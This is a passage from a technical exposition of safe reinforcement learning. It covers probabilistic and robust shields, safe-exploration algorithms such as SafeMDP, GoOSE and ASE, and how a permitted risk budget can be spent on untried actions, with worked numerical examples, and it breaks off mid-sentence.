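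The safety proof follows the budget over time. By the second rule, the expected next budget is never higher than the current one. (Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.) If the agent enters an unsafe state, its budget there is 1. Let Yₙ be the budget after n steps, or at the first violation if that comes sooner. Then

Pr(violation within n steps) ≤ E[Yₙ] ≤ Y₀ = θ.

This holds for every n and every adversary, so the total risk stays within θ however long the episode lasts. The agent also always has an allowed action, because its budget never falls below β(s), which is enough for the safest action.

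Conversely, if β is exact, the shield admits any policy that is safe against every adversary. After each history, such a policy has some worst-case probability of a violation from then on, and the agent can declare these probabilities as its budgets. They are never below β, because β is the lowest achievable risk. They meet the second rule because the worst-case risk now already includes the worst-case average of the later risks. The initial budget is at most θ because the policy is safe.

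If the computed β is too high by up to d, the agent may have to follow the safest policy in a small share of episodes. That share is at most

d / (d + θ − β(start)).

With an error of 0.001, a tolerated risk of 5% and a β(start) of 1%, it is 2.4%.

### From the learned model to the true one

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each state-action pair and build an interval MDP from Clopper–Pearson intervals that, with a chosen confidence, all contain the true probabilities.

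Their soundness theorem then guarantees, with this confidence, that every policy that follows the shield violates the specification in the true MDP with probability at most θ. The guarantee can fail if the samples are unrepresentative, and even when it holds, an episode can still violate the specification with probability up to θ. With 95% confidence and θ = 5%, the total chance of a violation in a given episode is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

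The second theorem compares the best policy under the shield with the best safe policy in the true MDP. It uses four quantities:

- η is the largest total variation distance between a pair's true distribution and any distribution in its learned set. It is a maximum over all pairs.
- H bounds the expected number of steps until the agent either violates the specification or reaches a part of the MDP where it no longer can.
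- κ is the slack. Some policy has a risk of at most θ − κ against every adversary.
- B bounds the total reward of an episode in absolute value.

The loss in reward is at most

2B · (ε_β + ηH / (κ + ηH)),

where ε_β is the share of episodes lost to an inexact β, as calculated above.

To see where the second term comes from, take the best safe policy in the true MDP. At each step, the adversary's distribution can lead to a different state than the true one with probability at most η, so over H steps the adversary can raise the policy's risk by at most ηH. The policy's worst-case risk may then exceed θ, and the shield would reject it even though it is safe in the true MDP. Suppose the agent instead follows the policy with slack in a share r = ηH/(κ + ηH) of episodes and the best policy in the rest. The episodes with slack leave rκ of the allowed risk unused, which equals the largest possible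 excess from the others, (1 − r)ηH. This mixture is safe against every adversary, so the shield admits it, and it differs from the best policy only in a share r of episodes.

With H = 10 and κ = 0.04, r is 71% when η is 0.01, 20% when η is 0.001 and 2.4% when η is 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in η takes about a hundred times as many samples, because the intervals narrow with the square root of the number of samples.

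The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero, but for larger models it gives little information about how soon. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the general formula H = n/pⁿ, where n is the number of states and p is the smallest transition probability. For ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, H is 10¹¹. For the 225-state grid in their experiments, H has more than 360 digits.

A second bound, for discounted rewards, avoids H. In its proof, the agent copies the best policy for T steps and then switches to the safest one. If no single reward exceeds Z in absolute value, the loss is at most

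2Z/(1 − γ) · (ε_β + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ)),

for whichever T makes it smallest. Δ is the largest difference between the learned and the true values of β. A longer T delays the switch, which costs less reward, but gives the adversary more steps in which to do damage. By a rough calculation, 20,000 samples per pair leave η at about 0.01 in the grid. Even with γ = 0.99, a generous slack of 0.5 and no other errors, the bracket is then about 0.9. The bound thus permits a loss of 90% of the whole range of possible values.

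### What the theorems require

Both theorems assume that the learned sets contain the true distributions. Soundness also requires the worst-case risk at the start to be at most θ, since otherwise no shield exists. Near-optimality requires this risk to be strictly below θ, because if the safest policy uses up the whole budget, κ is zero and the bound on r is 100% at any η above zero. *Probabilistic Shielding* assumes the same strict inequality, called Slater's condition, for a known model.

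The undiscounted bound also requires the correct transition graph. Every model in the learned set must have the same possible transitions, so the adversary can change the transitions' probabilities but can't add or remove any transitions.

If the shield uses a simplified model that leaves out details irrelevant to safety, each history in that model must also correspond to only one history in the full model. The simplified model of Pacman leaves out the coins, but it meets this condition because Pacman's path determines which coins are left.

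One of the test environments doesn't meet this condition. The agent fills a data buffer, but the shield tracks only a danger level and the time. The buffer gains and loses packets at random, so its level can't be determined from what the shield tracks. The best policy might take most of its risk when the buffer is nearly empty, but the agent can't declare a larger budget for those moments because budgets depend only on the simplified next state. The shield is still safe in this environment, but the near-optimality theorem doesn't apply.

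### Transitions that nobody has seen

Suppose a robot can wait in a safe corner, and all 20,000 samples of waiting have left it there. If the designer doesn't know the transition graph, the model must still include a possible jump from the corner into a pit. At an error of 1%, the upper bound on the probability of that jump is 0.026%. The adversary can use this probability at every step, so in the worst case the robot has a 7% chance of still being safe after 10,000 steps, and its risk over an unlimited time is 100%. If the same is true of every state, β is 1 everywhere and no shield exists for any tolerated risk below 100%.

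More samples lower the 0.026% but never make it zero. A transition with a probability of one in a million does not appear in 20,000 samples 98% of the time, and for any larger number of samples, some rarer transition would probably be missed too. Kueffner and colleagues' coin posed the same problem.

The usual remedy is to assume a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all next states seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, too little for another transition. If an action always leads to the same state and the permitted error is 1%, ruling out other transitions takes 104 samples for a p_min of 5% and 5,296 for a p_min of 0.1%. An untried action has lower bounds of zero, so the assumption doesn't rule out any next state for it.

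*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses p_min to show that an agent will eventually reach a target. If the target is at most n − 1 transitions away and each transition has probability at least p_min, the agent takes the direct route with probability at least p_min^(n − 1). The formula for H uses the same reasoning, which is why H grows so fast with the number of states.

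*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) calls p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios. Some earlier algorithms also required the number of states and the ability to restart a simulation from any state. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) makes the same assumption and notes that it requires much less than knowing the whole transition graph. For a shield, though, a p_min that is too high is dangerous because the method would then treat a rare failure as impossible, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

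### Four shields in six environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants of each of three environments:

| Environment | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
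| Bomb grid | Never step on a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Bomb grid with medics | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 99% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost, although 10% of moves go wrong | 50% | 4,624 |

The experiments compared four shields. The first, the true-model shield, uses the true probabilities, as in *Probabilistic Shielding*. The second applies the same construction to point estimates. The other two are robust, one with a known transition graph and one with only a known p_min. All but the first were built from between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair, with 95% confidence for the robust ones. The agent then trained under the shield with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

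With few samples, the robust shields sometimes could not be built, for example in slippery Pacman. In a model with 50,000 transitions and ten samples per pair, the upper bound on the probability of a possible but unseen outcome is 77%. The adversary can then steer Pacman into the ghost so often that even the safest policy exceeds the tolerated 50% risk. The shield with an unknown graph also needs a minimum number of samples before it can rule out unseen transitions.

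Where the robust shields could be built, they met the required probability. With few samples, they exceeded it by a wide margin and earned little reward. As the samples increased, the reward rose to nearly that of the true-model shield, with far fewer samples than the bounds suggest. The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards, for example in Pacman, despite its safety failures at small and moderate sample sizes.

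The safety measurements are coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, which is too few to distinguish 95% safety from 99%, since one violation lowers the measured safety by 6.7 percentage points. Four of the six environments also allow a violation in half of all episodes, which makes a robust shield easier to build. The 2025 experiments with known probabilities used similar tasks but allowed risks of only 0.1% to 5%. In one media streaming variant, the count of fast downloads is deterministic, so a shield given the graph needs hardly any data.

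The implementation also restricts the agent more than the theory does. The agent chooses a mixture of two actions, but a fixed rule divides the budget, giving every next state its β plus the same margin, as large as the current budget allows. In the left–right example, this always gives each side a budget of 0.1. With the earlier rewards of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, the agent can earn at most 3.5 per episode, while the best safe policy earns 5. This gap remains even with exact probabilities. The near-optimality theorem covers the shield with freely chosen budgets, so it doesn't apply to this simplified version.

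### The samples come before the shield

The simulator can start from any state and try any action, so the shield has no influence on the data. For the bomb grid, 20,000 samples of each state-action pair make 22.5 million trials. In the running example, the same procedure would try each action 20,000 times, causing about 400 falls with action b, which has a 2% risk, and 20,000 with action c, which is always fatal. These falls are harmless in a simulator. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues claim safety during and after learning, but by "learning" they mean training under the finished shield.

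Without a simulator, a shield built from whatever data exist would still be sound, because an untried pair gets an interval from 0 to 1, but near-optimality would not follow. For an untried b, the learned set includes certain death, which differs from the truth by 0.98. Because η is the maximum over all pairs, it stays at or above 0.98 until somebody tries b, however often the agent takes the harmless action a. The theorem therefore proves convergence if every pair receives more and more samples, but not that an agent under the shield would collect them. The budget can still permit an untried action with a small probability, as a later section explains.

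*Probabilistic Shielding* suggests collecting real-world data with a policy already known to be safe even though it sometimes acts at random. In the running example, an agent that takes action a but makes 5% of its choices at random would qualify. Its random choices lead it to try b and c but, as calculated earlier, rarely cause a fall. According to the paper, collecting data this way involves exactly zero constraint violations, but individual falls still happen because the constraint only limits their probability.

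The same paper proposes a loop that improves a cautious estimate of the model, updates the shield and then improves the policy. Neither paper tests this loop or proves that its agent would ever try b.

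## Letting tried actions vouch for similar untried ones

An agent can learn about an action without taking it if trials of similar actions count as evidence. This drops the second condition in the proof of lock-in, which ruled out such generalisation. The shields of Tappler and colleagues already pool data from states that look alike, but nothing guarantees that those states behave alike. The methods below require the designer to state in advance how much similar states or actions can differ. The agent then tries something new only if this bound proves it safe, so the shield can stop treating an untried action as unsafe without a risky first trial.

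### A margin that changes gradually

The simplest version needs a measurable quantity that shows how close a state is to danger, such as how much steeper the ground could get before a rover slips. Call this the margin q, and call a state safe if its margin is at least 0. The designer also supplies a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the agent has measured the margin at state z, the margin at any other state x is at least

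q(z) − L · d(x, z),

where d is the distance between the two. If this number isn't negative, the agent knows that x is safe before going there. A plain record of accidents can't give such a warning, because it shows only whether the agent fell, not how close it came.

Suppose six safe positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, have margins of 3, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.7. The agent starts at position 0, moves one position at a time and measures the exact margin at each position it reaches. It knows that the margin changes by at most 1 per step, so a margin of 2, for example, proves that everything within two steps is safe.

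| Position | Margin | Positions that a measurement there proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4 and 5 |

The first measurement certifies positions 1 to 3, and the next three add nothing. The agent never certifies position 4 or 5, although both are safe. No algorithm could do better from the same knowledge, because a margin of 0.5 at position 3 is compatible with any margin from −0.5 to 1.5 at position 4. The agent could find out the actual margin only by trying position 4, which might be unsafe. Similarly, an agent that starts at position 5 certifies position 4 but never gets to position 3.

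Generalisation has therefore moved the point of lock-in without removing it. How far it moves depends on L, the most the designer knows the margin can change per step. If L is 2, the agent stops at position 2. If L is above 3, it can't leave position 0, just like an agent that doesn't generalise.

### How SafeMDP enlarges its safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm, SafeMDP, that handles noisy measurements. It assumes that every action has a single outcome, which the designer knows, so the agent has to learn only which states are safe. SafeMDP also needs a set of safe starting states, each reachable from all the others without leaving the set. Without such a set, the agent could fail at its first step.

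SafeMDP estimates margins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at any two states, usually making it high for nearby states. Suppose that before any data arrive, the margins at two states each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the agent measures a margin of exactly 2 at the first state, its estimate for the second becomes 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. An interval of three standard deviations on each side runs from 0.49 to 3.11, so the second state looks safe. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from −1.6 to 3.6, and the state would remain uncertain.

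The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It certifies every state that the lower ends of the intervals and the limit L prove safe.
2. From these it keeps the states that it can reach in one step from its current inner set, and from which it can return to that set through certified states. They form the new inner set, the only states it may visit.
3. It looks for places in the inner set where a measurement at the upper end of the interval would certify a new state. It picks the one with the widest interval, walks there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.
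4. It updates all intervals, and stops when no such place has an interval wider than a tolerance ε.

SafeMDP thus uses a worst-case default to decide where it may go and a best-case default to decide which measurements might be useful. Useful measurements tend to be at the edge of the inner set, because a measurement deep inside it rarely proves anything about the states outside.

The return requirement in step 2 guards against one-way moves. A rover may be able to drive down into a crater safely and then find every way out too steep. SafeMDP doesn't enter a crater unless it has already certified a way back. This requirement also excludes some regions that are safe to stay in.

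### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem uses two sets to describe the limit of this process. Let R̄_ε(S₀) be the set of states that an agent can certify, reach and return from if it starts with the set S₀, learns margins only to within ε, and keeps expanding until nothing changes. R̄₀(S₀) is the corresponding set for an agent that learns margins exactly.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the margin obeys the limit L, that its squared norm (a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel) is at most B, and that the measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds σ. The starting set must be non-empty, safe and connected, as described above. The intervals extend √β_t standard deviations on each side, with

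β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · ln³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about the margin. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. Furthermore, let t* be the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_t* · γ_t*) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a point after at most t* measurements at which

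R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ inner set ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

Turchetta and colleagues call this complete exploration, but it is complete only relative to S₀ and L. In the six-position example, R̄₀(S₀) contains positions 0 to 3, so the theorem holds even though the agent misses a third of the safe positions. The tolerance ε can shrink the guaranteed set further. With ε = 0.6, a measured margin of 1.5 at position 2 counts as only 0.9, which isn't enough to certify position 3. The theorem then guarantees only positions 0 to 2, and the agent may or may not ever add position 3.

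The constants are too large for practical use. Even if γ were only 1, with δ at 1%, the formula would make each interval extend more than 480 standard deviations on each side after 100 measurements. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their experiment, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, a move that only just passes then has about an 8% chance of being below the threshold. They say this choice aims for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run.

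### A rover on Mars

The 2016 experiment used real height data from a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees as a safety margin. The patch contains a hill that the rover can't climb and a crater it can't leave.

In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. It left out some safe moves near the crater because the model would have needed more data to certify them. Each of the simpler versions failed in its own way:

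- Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck.
- Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- With random exploration, it also attempted an unsafe move.
- When it measured the most uncertain safe move instead of looking for useful ones, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The test covered a single patch of ground. The program also differed from the one in the theorem, since it certified moves as safe directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to choose where to measure.

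### GoOSE and the outer set

SafeMDP explores in every direction, including parts of the map irrelevant to the agent's task. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, corrected this with GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). It can be added to any algorithm that proposes where to go next without regard to safety.

GoOSE keeps the inner set and adds an outer set. The rule for the outer set is the same, except that it uses the upper ends of the intervals and subtracts ε:

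u(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some state z in the inner set,

where u(z) is the highest margin that z may still have. States in the outer set must also pass the reach and return tests under this optimistic reading. The task algorithm may propose any state in the outer set. If the proposal is also in the inner set, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE takes measurements inside the inner set that could help to certify the proposal, until the proposal either enters the inner set or drops out of the outer one. In the second case, the task algorithm has to propose something else.

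Suppose that in the six-position example the task algorithm proposes position 5. After the measurement at position 0, GoOSE adds positions 1 to 3 to its inner set all at once, whereas SafeMDP would add one position per iteration. The agent then moves to position 3 and measures a margin of 0.5. The margins at positions 1 and 2 can therefore be at most 2.5 and 1.5, too low to certify position 4, so positions 4 and 5 leave the outer set after two measurements.

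Safe states can leave the outer set, which contains only the states that the agent might still certify. If a shield discards everything outside this set, its user shouldn't take that as proof that the discarded states are dangerous.

GoOSE's guarantee has the same form as SafeMDP's. The agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and if the task requires enough exploration, then after at most t* measurements the inner set contains R̄_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R̄₀(S₀). In practice, tasks often require less exploration than that. In 800 artificial grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first path to the goal. In 64 tasks on maps of 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP, and its exploration cost was 13% of SafeMDP's. A rival method with no guarantee of finding a path needed slightly more measurements than GoOSE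 on the Mars maps, but its exploration cost was 0.7% of SafeMDP's because it was designed to keep it low.

### Analogies between actions with random outcomes

SafeMDP and GoOSE are given the effect of every action and learn which states are dangerous. A shield usually has the reverse problem, in which the unsafe states are known but the transition probabilities are not. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) addresses this case with a method called analogous safe-state exploration (ASE). The agent is given the reward of each state-action pair, and negative rewards mark the dangerous ones. It has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to states from which it can no longer avoid danger.

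Their example is a tightrope walker who must cross between two tall buildings and has a practice rope a few feet above the ground. A step has the same effect on both ropes, so the walker can learn about the dangerous rope on the harmless one. The designer describes this similarity with two functions. The analogy function α translates each next state of one pair into the corresponding next state of another. It turns "one metre along the practice rope" into "one metre along the real rope". The distance Δ limits how much the probabilities can differ after this translation:

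Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ, summed over all next states s′.

When estimates are transferred from one rope to the other, Δ is added to their error bound. Suppose the agent has practised a step often enough that its estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 0.04 in total, and that Δ between the ropes is 0.02. After translation by α, the same estimates differ from the true probabilities on the real rope by at most 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 in total.

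ASE also assumes a known minimum transition probability, like the p_min of earlier sections. If the agent never slipped while practicing, the chance of a slip on the real rope is at most 0.06. If p_min is 0.1, every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1, so the chance of a slip must be zero. The agent can therefore certify the first step onto the real rope as safe before taking it. ASE tolerates no risk, so it would never permit action b of the running example, which has a 2% risk of a fall.

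### How an optimistic plan picks what to practise

ASE starts with a set of safe pairs that the agent can't leave by accident, and within which it can get from any state to any other. An edge is an action outside this set that is available in a state inside it. To avoid testing every edge, ASE lets a plan decide which ones matter:

1. It computes the best policy under the most favourable probabilities within its intervals, as optimistic algorithms do, and lists the pairs that this policy would visit.
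2. If all of them are certified, the agent follows the policy.
3. If not, ASE finds the edges that the plan would use, and looks inside the certified set for pairs that are analogous to those edges or to actions on a way back from them. The agent goes and practises those.
4. After each new sample, ASE recomputes the intervals, adds whatever it can now certify and makes a new plan.

If the agent learns from experience that the desired route is worse than it looked, it changes its plan and stops collecting data for that route. R-max, by contrast, would try everything it can reach.

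Certifying an edge also requires a certified way back. On the tightrope, the agent must learn to turn round and return from every point before it may take the first step.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Like R-max, ASE has a PAC-MDP guarantee, which in this case limits the number of steps at which the agent does more than ε worse than the best safe policy. A policy is safe here if it uses only state-action pairs from which the agent can return to the starting set with certainty and without danger.

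This limit is stronger than SafeMDP's because the agent ends up close to the best safe policy, instead of covering whatever it could certify. It requires an extra assumption. For any safe set the agent may have certified so far and any truly safe edge, there must be a way back on which every action has a counterpart inside the set at a distance of at most p_min/4. Without this assumption, Roderick and colleagues write, the agent might at some point be unable to expand the safe set and act suboptimally forever. The six positions are an example of this failure, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

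The proof is not meant to give a realistic number of samples. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the formula requires over a trillion samples of a pair, before constant factors.

With ordinary settings, ASE did well in two small simulations. One was a grid where the agent could jump between five islands surrounded by dangerous squares. The other was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where some jumps make a later fall unavoidable. In the game, taking the same action in two situations counted as analogous if the situations differed only in horizontal position on the same kind of surface. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each agent encountered.

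| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Mostly greedy with random steps | 915 | 768 |
| Optimistic planning with intervals | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

The first three algorithms also used the analogies, so knowing the analogies wasn't enough to prevent accidents. Roderick and colleagues built safe versions of the first two, and a version of ASE that expands in all directions. These avoided every unsafe state too, but took many more suboptimal steps than ASE before they converged.

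### Why the gap can close in continuous space

In the six-position example, the agent gets stuck because it can only take whole steps, and a margin of 0.5 proves only that the next half step is safe. If it could stop anywhere, and the margin changed linearly between positions, it could go from position 3 to 3.5 and measure a margin of 0.65 there. That would certify everything up to 4.15, so the agent could move to position 4 and continue in the same way to position 5.

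Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, prove a result of this kind for machines such as cars, whose equations of motion the designer knows. The margin is again unknown, for example because nobody has mapped the obstacles. Let T be the longest excursion the agent may make from its safe set before returning. With high probability, the agent stays safe, and after finitely many measurements it has certified every point it can visit on such an excursion while keeping a true margin of at least ε. The region it eventually certifies therefore depends on the true margins along the way, and no longer on how far a single measurement reaches. If T is long enough and ε is below 0.5, this region includes the whole line from 0 to 5.

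The bound on the number of measurements also no longer depends on how finely the space is divided. SafeMDP's bound includes the number of states in R̄₀(S₀), which could be in the thousands on the 8,400-square Mars patch. Prajapat and colleagues' bound has no such factor, and their agent may take its next measurement at any permitted point that is uncertain enough.

The theorem requires that the agent be able to approach the edge of its certified region and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise, with an unsafe zone somewhere ahead. The agent has to approach the zone to learn where it begins, and by the time it detects the danger, it can't stop the pendulum. No method can explore such a system fully and stay safe, so the theorem excludes it. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally meet the condition.

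Random movements restrict exploration in a different way. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* by Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extends GoOSE to robots that may skid, with known probabilities for each outcome. A state counts as completely safe only if it is safe in itself, the robot is guaranteed a way back from it to the starting set, and the robot can reach it without risking a landing on a state that hasn't passed the first two tests. Suppose a forward move in the six-position example sometimes carries the agent one position too far. Moving forward from position 2 could then land the agent on position 4, which it hasn't certified, so it isn't allowed to make that move. It can reach position 3 only by skidding there from position 1.

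### Safe behaviour that no safe path leads to

If the equations of motion are also unknown, the agent can't be sure of reaching the place where it wants to take a measurement. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) solves this problem for an agent that nobody resets after a mistake. The agent keeps a set of models compatible with its data and follows only policies that are safe under all of them and end in a known safe set. Among these policies, it picks one that would lead to an informative state under at least one of the models. It then either reaches that state and learns from the measurement, or ends up elsewhere and learns that this model was wrong.

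The limit is now a set of policies instead of a set of places. Prajapat and colleagues guarantee that after finitely many updates the agent can use every policy that is safe with a tolerance ε and connected to the policies it has already certified. Two policies are connected if the agent could gradually change one into the other through only safe policies. The tolerance can't be arbitrarily small if the movements are noisy.

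They acknowledge that the agent "cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies", because finding them would require trying policies that might be unsafe. For example, a car approaching a gap in the road can safely stop before it or clear it at high speed, but at any speed in between it falls in. An agent that starts by driving slowly and speeds up a little at a time never gets to the fast option. The guarantee doesn't cover the jump, even if jumping would be by far the best policy.

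Six safe positions with a gap in the evidence, a crater without a certified exit and a jump across a road are all cases of lock-in. More time doesn't help in any of them, but a larger starting set might, if someone can supply one.

### If the assumed similarity is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on how similar the designer assumes states are, and overestimating similarity has very different consequences from underestimating it. If the designer assumes states are less similar than they are, for example by choosing too high a limit L, the agent stays safe but gets locked in earlier. The agent's experience won't reveal the mistake, so it will persist unless somebody examines the data and lowers the limit.

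If the designer assumes that states are more similar than they are, the agent certifies states that may be dangerous. Suppose that the margins at positions 4 and 5 are −0.4 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 1.7, and that the designer assumes a limit of 0.5 per step when the true one is 1. The agent then concludes from the margin of 3 at position 0 that all six positions are safe, and it may walk straight into position 4. Here the error is detectable, because the margin falls from 3 to 2 between positions 0 and 1, which is more than the assumed limit allows. But if the ground were almost flat up to position 3 and ended in a cliff, every measurement before the accident would be consistent with the assumption.

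With a Gaussian process, the same error is assuming too high a correlation. In the earlier example, a measured margin of 2 and a correlation of 0.9 put the chance that the neighbouring state is unsafe at about 1 in 55,000. If the true correlation is 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 8. For ASE, the error is setting Δ too small. If the real rope is slippery and the practice rope isn't, practising without a slip leads the agent to certify a step that can kill it.

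In the form that the theorems cover, SafeMDP and GoOSE also can't revoke a wrong certificate. Their lower bounds on the margin never fall, which is harmless as long as all the intervals are correct. If the agent later measures a negative margin in a certified state, the old bound stays in place and the agent may still go there.

The designer therefore needs good evidence about the similarity before the agent starts. Turchetta and colleagues concede in the GoOSE paper that the limit L is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and their experiments use only the Gaussian process to certify states. For the first rover experiment, they had to tune the kernel to make the rover both safe and able to explore. For the later one, they fitted the kernel to each site using 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map. They suggest satellite images could provide these measurements. The rover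 then avoids a risky first trial partly because another instrument has already measured the terrain, including places the rover may never go.

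## Spending a permitted risk on untried actions

The methods of the last section take an untried action only after other evidence has shown that it is safe. If the specification tolerates some risk, the agent can take the action without that evidence, but only so rarely that the total risk stays within the limit even if the action is fatal. This requires a baseline policy with a risk below the limit. The agent can use the difference between the limit and the baseline's risk, called the slack, for its first trials.

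### How often the agent can risk a trial

Suppose the specification permits an accident in at most 5% of episodes and the baseline policy has one in 1%. The shield keeps its pessimistic default and assumes that an untried action is certain to cause an accident. Before each episode, a random draw picks the trial with probability p and the baseline otherwise. The total risk is then at most

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.01.

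Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 4.0%.

The first trial comes after 1/p, or about 25 episodes on average, and there is a 98% chance that it comes within 100.

In the example of the harmless action a and the untried action b, this rule ends the lock-in. Action a is the baseline, with a worst-case risk of 0.26% after 2,000 trials. The agent can therefore take b in 4.7% of episodes and first does so after 21 episodes on average. The proof of lock-in assumed that the shield blocks every action it treats as unsafe. Here the shield still treats b as unsafe but only limits how often the agent takes it.

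The rule requires a shield that allows randomised choices. A shield that can only allow or block an action must block an untried one, because allowing it would permit a risk of 100%. The budget-carrying shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead restricts the probability distribution over actions. With a budget of 5% and a safest alternative with a 1% risk, it lets the agent choose the untried action with the 4% probability calculated here.

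The limit applies to the whole episode, so all untried actions have to share the 4%. If there are ten and the agent treats them equally, each waits about 250 episodes for its first trial. An action that is hard to reach need not wait longer. Suppose the agent gets to the right state in only 10% of episodes, and the baseline's risk from there is still 1%. The agent can then plan a trial in 40% of episodes, because it will reach the state in only a tenth of them, and it still takes the action in 4% of all episodes.

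The formula gives p = 0 if the baseline's risk equals the permitted limit. This is always the case when the specification permits no risk, because the baseline must then have zero risk too. The formula also requires knowing the baseline's risk. Showing that this risk is at most 1%, using a Clopper–Pearson interval with an error probability of 1%, takes 528 baseline episodes without an accident.

### How the rate rises with evidence

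After some trials, the shield no longer has to assume certain death. If u is the upper bound on the action's risk, the permitted rate becomes

p = (0.05 − 0.01) / (u − 0.01),

until u falls to 5% and the agent may take the action in every episode.

| Trials so far, all without an accident | Worst-case risk u | Share of episodes with a trial | Average wait for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0% | 25 episodes |
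| 10 | 41% | 10% | 10 episodes |
| 20 | 23% | 18% | 5.6 episodes |
| 50 | 10% | 44% | 2.3 episodes |
| 104 | 5.0% | 100% | 1 episode |

The 104 trials take about 440 episodes in total, compared with about 2,600 if the rate stayed at 4%. (A shield that updates after every trial would need confidence sequences, which are wider than these intervals, so the rate would rise more slowly.)

Action c is always fatal, so its worst-case risk stays at 100% and the rate at which the agent tries it never rises. After two falls in two trials, the lower end of the interval for its risk is 7%, which is above the limit, so the agent can stop testing it. Random steps that ignored the shield caused about 333 falls from c before the shield accepted b.

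In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) analyse S-OPS, a 2025 algorithm that applies the same formula to whole policies. It replaces u with an upper bound on a candidate policy's expected cost. They point out that the resulting rate is always above zero, so the algorithm can collect data about a policy before anyone knows it is safe.

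### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Since the slack is limited, the agent should use it to try actions that might be useful. Researchers study this problem in constrained MDPs, where every action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a limit. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost is the probability of an accident.

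Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced an algorithm for this setting called OptPess-LP. The designer supplies the limit τ and a baseline policy with a known expected cost c⁰ below τ. The algorithm has to learn the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. Before each episode, it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates all three from the data, with an error margin for each state-action pair that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a).
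2. It adds a multiple of this margin to the pair's estimated reward, and another multiple to its estimated cost. A rarely tried pair therefore looks both more rewarding and more dangerous than the data suggest.
3. It calculates the baseline's expected cost from the raised costs. If the result is at least (τ + c⁰)/2, the agent follows the baseline for this episode.
4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose expected cost stays within τ even with the raised costs, and uses a linear program to find the one with the highest raised reward.

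At the start, the baseline fails the test in step 3 because its actions still have wide margins. The agent then repeats the baseline and learns nothing about untried actions. Once the baseline passes with room left under the limit, policies close to it become available. Some of these take an untried action with a small probability, as in the calculation above.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP uses has an expected cost within the limit. Its regret over K episodes of H steps is of order

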